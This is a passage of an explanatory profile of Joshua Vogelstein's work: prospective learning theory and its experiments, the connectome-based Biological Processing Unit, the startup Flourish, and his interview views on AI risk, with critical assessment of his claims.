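Any rule that ignores the date will be wrong half the time in the long run, however much data is available. Each answer that is right on an odd day is wrong on an even one, so a rule that errs on a share e of odd days errs on a share 1 − e of even days, and the average is ½. Retraining every day can make things worse, since a mouse that always goes where the food was yesterday never finds it. But a learner that keeps separate records for odd and even days can soon learn both rules and predict where the food will be on day 1,001.

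De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Prospective Learning*, used an example with this structure to prove that learners blind to time can fail completely. Their general theory, which they presented at the NeurIPS conference, models the data as a stochastic process. This is a random sequence of inputs and correct answers, (X₁, Y₁), (X₂, Y₂) and so on, whose distribution may change and whose members may depend on one another. Using the data up to time t, the learner chooses an infinite sequence of rules, h = (h₁, h₂, …), with one for each moment. The prospective risk of that sequence is its expected average loss over the whole future, given the past:

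R_t(h) = E[ lim (1/τ) · Σ ℓ(s, h_s(X_s), Y_s) | data up to t ]

The sum runs over the τ moments after t, and τ goes to infinity in the limit. The authors use a version of the limit that exists even if the average does not converge. The loss ℓ lies between 0 and 1, and for a simple question it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The Bayes risk is the lowest risk that any learner could achieve with the same data. It is 0 in the mouse example, where a rule that ignores the date has a risk of ½.

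Their method, prospective empirical risk minimization, picks the sequence of rules that would have worked best on past data. The main theorem states that, after enough time, its risk will be as close to the Bayes risk as one likes, with a probability as close to 1 as one likes. There are two conditions:

1. The learner chooses from a set of sequences that may grow over time, and the risk of the best sequence in the set approaches the Bayes risk.
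2. The past losses of all the sequences in the set become reliable estimates of their future losses, with a worst-case gap that shrinks toward zero on average.

The second condition, which matters most, is that the distribution may change only in ways regular enough for past success to predict future success. The mouse's schedule meets this condition, but if someone could rearrange the doors arbitrarily tomorrow, records of earlier days would not help. The proof, which builds on work by the learning theorist Steve Hanneke, covers a finite family of processes and gives no general figure for how much data is enough. For a schedule that repeats with a known period, the authors showed that the amount needed grows at most in proportion to the period.

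They illustrated the theory with four scenarios, which are easiest to follow as predictions of coin flips:

1. The flips are independent and the odds never change. This is the PAC setting.
2. The flips are independent but the odds change. If heads has a probability of 0.2 at odd times and 0.8 at even times, the best learner is wrong 20% of the time, and one with a fixed guess is wrong 50% of the time.
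3. Each flip depends on the one before. If the coin repeats its last result only 10% of the time, the next flip is easy to predict but a distant one is not, so every learner's long-run error is ½. The authors therefore gave the near future more weight. When each step counts for 10% less than the one before, the lowest achievable risk is 0.357.
4. The learner's own prediction affects the next flip, which brings the problem close to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to act by trial and error.

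The main experiments covered scenarios 2 and 3. In one, the correct labels flipped every 20 steps. In others, a network had to classify handwritten digits or small photographs while the task changed every 10 steps, in a cycle of four. The prospective network received the time as an extra input, encoded as 50 sine and cosine waves, and its error approached the Bayes risk. Three existing methods for learning from changing data did much worse, because each produced a single rule for the whole future.

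The set-up favoured the new method, however. The waves had periods of 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 50 steps, and the regular schedules repeated every 40, so one wave had exactly the same period. None of the three methods compared with the new one received the time. The results are good evidence that a learner needs to know the time in such problems, but they do not show that this method uses it better than a good forecasting model would. The researchers also asked two early language models, Llama-7B and Gemma-7B, to continue sequences like those in the first three scenarios, and the models did no better with more data. Both are far weaker than current models, and the researchers did not consider the test conclusive even then.

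### Foraging and control

In 2025 Kording, Vogelstein, Chaudhari and Verstynen presented the idea to neuroscientists in the *Neuron* article *Toward a science of prospective learning*. *Prospective Learning in Retrospect* (Bai, Shuai and colleagues, 2025) examined how much the form in which a network receives the time matters. On a task that drifted steadily in one direction and so never repeated, powers of time (t, t², t³ and so on) were the best input, and the waves did worse. The waves did better on a repeating schedule, so a user has to know or guess what kind of change to expect when choosing the input. The team also built a version from boosted decision trees, a relative of the forests in Vogelstein's DARPA grant, and it learned faster than the neural network.

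Their other new test was foraging. An agent moves along a track of seven cells, two of which offer food and are three steps apart. The food switches between these two cells every 10 steps and dwindles after it appears. The best strategy is to leave one cell while it still has some food and arrive at the other just as its food appears. The agent earns nothing on the way, so it must give up a small reward now for a larger one later. It must also learn in a single run, with no resets. A standard reinforcement learning agent did not find the right timing. An agent trained to minimize prospective risk came closer but left a few steps too early. When the team also gave it the current time, it matched the best strategy. The team called these results preliminary.

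*Optimal Control of the Future via Prospective Learning with Control* (Bai, Acharyya and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to agents whose actions affect what happens next. The agent starts by moving almost at random to collect data. It then trains one model to predict the reward at each place and time, and another to predict the total reward that follows from being there. Before each move, the agent lists every path it could take over the next few steps. With three possible moves and six steps, there are 3⁶ = 729 paths. It scores each path with the first model and uses the second to estimate the reward after the path ends. It then draws a path at random, favoring high scores, takes the first step, and plans again.

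The team proved that, under assumptions like those of the 2024 theorem, minimizing risk on past data eventually leads to the best possible policy. How quickly it does so is an open problem. On the foraging track, standard reinforcement learning algorithms took orders of magnitude longer to learn than the new agent, even when given the time as an input. But this is an easy test of control, because the agent's actions change only its own position and don't affect when the food comes and goes. Listing every path would also be impractical in a larger environment, so the team suggests a more selective search for those cases.

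### How much of this is new?

People who first hear about prospective learning often think it already exists under another name. De Silva and colleagues answered them in an appendix titled "Isn't this just...", which goes through the candidates one by one.

| Field | Usual aim | How prospective learning differs, according to the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Online learning | Do almost as well as the best fixed rule in hindsight, even against an adversary | The best rule may change, and the learner tries to predict how |
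| Continual learning | Learn new tasks and still perform well on old ones | Only future performance counts, and nobody tells the learner when the task changes |
| Forecasting | Predict a series over a set horizon | The learner must have an answer for any future time |
| Reinforcement learning | Find one policy for acting in the world, usually over many attempts | The best policy may change, there is one attempt, and the learner may only be predicting |

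The reply is persuasive for the standard forms of online and continual learning. In the 2023 paper, the Future Learning Collective tested two common online methods on a task whose labels flipped every 500 steps. One method's error jumped at every switch, while the other method learned the first task but failed on the second.

Forecasting is harder to distinguish from prospective learning. De Silva and his co-authors grant that probabilistic forecasts can reach arbitrarily far ahead, and their main objection is that numerical errors accumulate. Forecasters have also long used the season or the day of the week as an input, much as the prospective network uses its waves. For a repeating schedule, De Silva and his co-authors note that their method is equivalent to solving a separate ordinary learning problem for each point in the cycle. Their contribution here is more a general account of when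 such techniques must work than a new technique. The boundary with reinforcement learning is also becoming less clear. The researchers cite recent work in that field on changing environments and single lives, and the control algorithm takes its planning strategy from it.

Another objection is that a learner whose predictions don't affect the future doesn't need to look far ahead, since it can retrain whenever new data arrives. The authors reply that a learner judged only on its current loss doesn't have to learn how the data changes, and that its designer would have to keep retraining it forever. They accept that the two approaches are closely related when change is slow. Their argument is strongest for abrupt but regular changes, like the mouse's, because retraining always comes too late.

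It is less clear how often such changes occur in practice, and whether existing tools already handle them. De Silva and his co-authors concluded in 2024 that it was not yet known in which real applications prospective learning would outperform the standard approach. Vogelstein has nevertheless forecast that all AI will use it. The foraging experiments do not settle the question, because they used a simulated track with seven cells and a perfectly regular food supply.

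## Brain-based AI, the company Flourish and his public views

Prospective learning is modeled on an ability animals have, not on their anatomy. In July 2025, Vogelstein's group tried using anatomy instead. In *Biological Processing Units*, Yu, Qin and colleagues (2025) turned the fruit fly larva's connectome into an artificial network, the Biological Processing Unit (BPU), and tested it on pictures and chess puzzles. Vogelstein is the last of the paper's seven authors, who also include his brother Jacob.

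### From connectome to network

The BPU has about 3,000 artificial neurons and 65,000 connections. The weight of each connection is the number of synapses from one neuron's axon to another's dendrites, with a positive sign if the sending neuron excites its targets and a negative sign if it inhibits them. The team inferred the sign from the neurotransmitter each neuron releases.

At each step, every neuron in the network multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection and adds up the results. It passes on the total if it is positive and stays silent otherwise. Suppose a neuron receives five synapses from an excitatory neuron and three from an inhibitory one. If both senders have an activity of 1, the total is 5 − 3 = 2. If the inhibitory neuron's activity rises to 2, the total is 5 − 6 = −1, and the receiving neuron falls silent.

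A picture enters through 430 sensory neurons at the first step. Activity then circulates through the whole network for a set number of steps, which the team matched to the length of the larva's sensory pathways. The answer comes from 218 output neurons, which in the larva send signals to motor circuits and hormone glands. Training adjusts only the weights that carry the picture to the sensory neurons and those that turn the output neurons' activity into an answer, while the copied weights stay fixed.

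These trained weights outnumber the copied ones. The handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test, have 784 pixels each, so connecting every pixel to every sensory neuron takes 784 × 430 = 337,120 weights, about five times as many as are copied from the larva. The small colour photographs in CIFAR-10 need about 1.3 million.

The BPU classified 98% of the MNIST digits and 58% of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. The comparison model, a simple layered network with the same number of trained weights and a fixed random layer in the middle, scored 97% and 52%. Neither BPU score is high for the field, since networks passed 98% on MNIST in the 1990s and the best now exceed 99% on CIFAR-10. But Yu and her co-authors wanted to know what a brain circuit could do without any tuning, and the six-point lead on CIFAR-10 is a reasonable sign that the fixed circuit contributes something.

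For chess, they put a trained encoder in front of the BPU. The first version represents the board as a graph whose edges are all the pieces' potential moves, labelled with features such as captures and defences. With 232,912 trained parameters, it solved 59% of puzzles after training on 10,000 games and 63% after a million. According to the paper's abstract, the 59% result is nearly ten times better than that of any size of transformer, the type of network behind large language models.

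A second version, with an image-style encoder and about two million parameters, beat a transformer of the same size. After the team added a search that looks six moves ahead, it solved 91.7% of the puzzles and outperformed a transformer with nine million parameters. That transformer had no such search, so this last comparison provides little evidence about the fly's wiring.

### Whether the wiring matters

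Fixed networks with random connections can also be useful, because they mix the inputs in many ways and training the output weights then selects the helpful mixtures. To show that the larva's wiring matters, researchers would have to compare it with a scrambled version that is otherwise as similar as possible. The usual method takes two connections, say A → B and C → D, and swaps their targets to give A → D and C → B. After many swaps, every neuron still has the same number of inputs and outputs, but different partners.

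Yu and colleagues did not run this control. Unlike the BPU, their comparison network has a random middle layer, and signals pass through it once instead of circulating. Either difference could explain the six points. In the chess experiments, they did not test the encoders without the BPU, so the encoders may account for most of the performance. The first encoder is given the possible moves, while a transformer has to learn from examples how the pieces move.

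Another of their experiments suggests that coarse features of the wiring may be enough. They enlarged the BPU up to five times by adding artificial neurons, and its CIFAR-10 score rose with every increase in size. The new connections were drawn at random from a statistical model that preserved only how strongly neurons tend to send and receive signals, and how strongly the sensory, internal and output groups connect. The experiment shows that the network can improve without more copied wiring, but not that the connectome's details are useless, because the original connectome remained intact inside the larger network.

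Other researchers have since run the missing control on related networks. Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, used the wiring of an adult male fly's central nervous system, with 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections. They trained one copy to add numbers and another to match short descriptions to sequences of touches and movements on a fly's legs. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) reported a similar comparison for a network that steers a simulated fly. Therianos (2026), in *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome*, compared the larva's wiring with 1,000 scrambled versions, without training any of them.

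| Test | Real wiring | Scrambled wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Adult fly: new additions answered correctly | 92.8% | 67.9% |
| Adult fly: new scenes matched to descriptions | 61.6% | 44.2% |
| Adult fly: steering error in sharp turns (lower is better) | 8.29 | 13.55 |
| Larva: largest one-step amplification relative to long-run gain | 1.325 | 1.309 |
| Larva: share of neurons active after a narrow input | about 20% | about 67% |

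The adult results are good evidence that a fly's wiring can help a network learn. In a larger run of the language test, none of 20 scrambled versions did as well as the real wiring. But Cho and colleagues trained the strength of every connection, whereas the BPU keeps the larva's own strengths, so their result does not carry over directly to the BPU. They also found that about 30% of the real connections are paired with one running the other way, against 0.5% after scrambling, so a simple preference for two-way connections might account for much of the benefit. They cite two earlier studies in which most or all of the advantage of biological wiring disappeared under a fair comparison.

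The larval results are more relevant to the BPU. Therianos found that the number and strength of each neuron's connections largely determine how strongly the network responds and how many independent patterns of activity it can hold. The exact wiring mainly determines where activity goes. Activity from a narrow input stays within about a fifth of the real network but spreads through most of a scrambled one. It is unknown whether the exact wiring helps the BPU classify photographs. Training a scrambled BPU in the same way on CIFAR-10 would test this directly and take little compute.

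### The efficiency claims

On his website, Vogelstein describes a 2025 algorithm, apparently the BPU, as "100,000x more efficient than transformer". The paper doesn't support this. It reports no measurements of energy or computing time, and the "nearly 10x" in the abstract refers to puzzle accuracy after 10,000 training games. Efficiency could also mean learning from less data, but the training sets ranged from 10,000 games to a million, a factor of only 100. One BPU model did learn far more from a small set of games than the transformers did, helped by an encoder that already contained information about how the pieces move.

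The website also calls the algorithm the "first transcoded neural network". Yu and her co-authors cite earlier networks modelled on parts of the adult fly's brain, so the claim can be true only of a network modelled on a whole brain.

The press has also reported a tenfold figure, but it describes a goal of Flourish, the company Vogelstein co-founded. In *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*, Deutscher (2026) reported that the company hopes to cut power use by more than an order of magnitude. The figure seems to come from comparing the company's target of 50 watts with the power draw of a server-grade graphics chip, which is about twelve times as high. According to Flourish, one such chip uses about 30 times as much power as a human brain, or 600 watts compared with about 20. The figure does not measure anything Flourish has built. Copying a connectome would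 not by itself save energy, because a copy running on an ordinary chip would use that chip's usual power.

### Flourish

Vogelstein is most interested in how a brain learns. He told Brain Inspired that he cares less about how it gives the right answer once it has learned, which he compared to the work of a calculator. He suggested training one half of a fly's brain and not the other, then comparing the wiring of the two. The BPU cannot show how a brain learns because its copied connections are frozen. Yu and her co-authors proposed letting the connections change in limited ways, and moving on to larger connectomes, eventually a human one.

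Flourish aims to build AI that learns continuously, as people do, on about 50 watts. Reardon, one of its founders, says a language model needs a vast library to learn English, while a baby needs only a few hundred thousand utterances. Vogelstein had made a similar point in 2024, when he marvelled that a two-year-old can learn the word "freezing" without a thousand labelled examples.

The company does not yet know how to build such a system. It plans an in-house neuroscience lab with electron microscopes to study cortical columns, small groups of neurons that many neuroscientists regard as basic processing units of the cortex. According to Deutscher, it expects a breakthrough within five years. Before then, it wants to put a continuously learning model on consumer devices, and it is discussing a suitable processor with a chipmaker.

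Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported in April that Flourish was seeking money at that valuation. The company emerged from stealth in June with $500 million. Jeff Bezos provided about a fifth, and the other investors included Google's venture arm GV, Lux Capital and Catalio Capital. At least two of the backers had ties to the founders, since Vogelstein is a venture partner at Catalio and Reardon is one at Lux.

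Accounts of who founded Flourish differ. Deutscher names only Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist who sold his previous company, CTRL-Labs, to Meta, and Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive. Vogelstein's profile at the investment firm Catalio, *Joshua T. Vogelstein, Ph.D*, lists him as a co-founder, as does a report by the business site citybiz. The report is reprinted on Simplify's *Flourish AI*, a page that mostly describes an unrelated company with the same name. In it, Catalio's co-founder George Petrocheilos says that Catalio itself co-founded Flourish and co-led its first funding round.

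Catalio is well placed to know who founded Flourish, but it also has an interest in the answer. Vogelstein's brother Jacob co-founded Catalio with Petrocheilos, and the two are its managing partners. Petrocheilos traces the idea for Flourish to MICrONS, a US intelligence research programme on brains and AI that Jacob conceived and led. The two lists of founders are compatible if Reardon and Williams run the company and the Vogelsteins helped to start it, but none of these accounts gives Joshua Vogelstein a job title or describes his work there.

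How he came to the company is also unclear. The BPU paper lists a second affiliation for him, Pomegranate Intelligence of Baltimore, which he shared with co-authors Yu and Jason Brown. Catalio does not list Pomegranate among the companies he co-founded, and its relation to Flourish, if any, is not public. On his website he writes only "now: stealth startup". He seems to have stayed at Johns Hopkins, where Catalio still listed him as an associate professor in June 2026.

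### Time, efficiency and a forecast

Vogelstein gave his most detailed public remarks on the future of AI in the 2024 Brain Inspired interview. He made what he called a "somewhat obnoxious" prediction that "basically everything" in AI would use the principles of prospective learning within five to seven years, or by 2029 to 2031.

His reason was that almost every real problem changes with time. He described a camera that monitors a public pool at night in case someone falls in. Dirt builds up on the lens and the electronics age, so the pictures get worse in a way the designer can foresee, and a good system would allow for it. He accepted that if the changes are too chaotic to learn, knowing the time only adds noise.

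The forecast has at least two years left, and it will be hard to score. In the same interview, Vogelstein said that transformers are "kind of onto this idea" and that almost everyone may be working on it in some form. A standard transformer tracks the order of words in a text, but not the date or time of events. If tracking order is enough, the forecast was already true when he made it. But if a system must predict how its own best rule will change, the rest of the field has shown little sign so far of adopting the method.

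The interviewer, Paul Middlebrooks, asked whether adding prospective learning to today's training would waste even more power. Vogelstein expected the opposite, because a system that anticipates change should need less data. He blamed many of AI's technical failures on designers who ignored time, and cited Google Flu Trends, which predicted flu cases from web searches less accurately than a rule that repeated the latest figure. The example shows that a model can fail when the world changes, but not that anticipating change works better, because the rule that beat Google's was itself retrospective and adjusted only after each change.

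Even if he is right about data, lower costs could lead people to use AI more, so total power use might still rise. Vogelstein had a different worry, saying he had "fear around who's in charge of AI today" and about what more efficient AI would mean for everyone else. He did not elaborate. Flourish now promises more efficient AI, but the citybiz report on the company quotes only his brother, not him.

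### AI risk

Middlebrooks then raised "AI doomerism", the view that AI may eventually kill everyone. Vogelstein replied that because AI is a powerful tool, it will harm many people and help many others, and already does both. He would rather discuss whom it harms today and how to protect the billions of people who have no say in it. He said that AI was already killing people but did not name the systems or events involved.

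Middlebrooks objected that extinction would be the worst outcome. Vogelstein answered that the worst outcome depends on who you are. For someone AI kills today, he said, the catastrophe has already happened, and the people who warn about extinction are often not the ones suffering now. He also said he could not estimate the probabilities or the costs, and that work on a distant danger may prove useless. For example, preventing AI from killing everyone in 200 years would make no difference if an asteroid were going to kill everyone in 100.

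The asteroid argument is weak. It applies to any effort with future benefits, including efforts to reduce the harms he cares about, and it matters only in proportion to the chance that the asteroid comes first. If that chance is 1%, work to prevent the later disaster keeps 99% of its expected value. Uncertainty about the probabilities doesn't support his view, because someone who cannot estimate a risk cannot assume it is small. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, and the victims would include the people AI is harming today.

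His reply about perspective is more convincing. Someone losing a home or a life to a faulty system has good reason to put that first, and harm that is already happening does not have to be predicted. Vogelstein also said he was not telling anyone what to worry about and that he cares about future people too. On that reading, he and people who fear extinction disagree mainly about how to divide attention and money, and he gave no figures for either.

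He did not discuss alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, and he proposed no law or policy. He does not appear to have published a position on either since.
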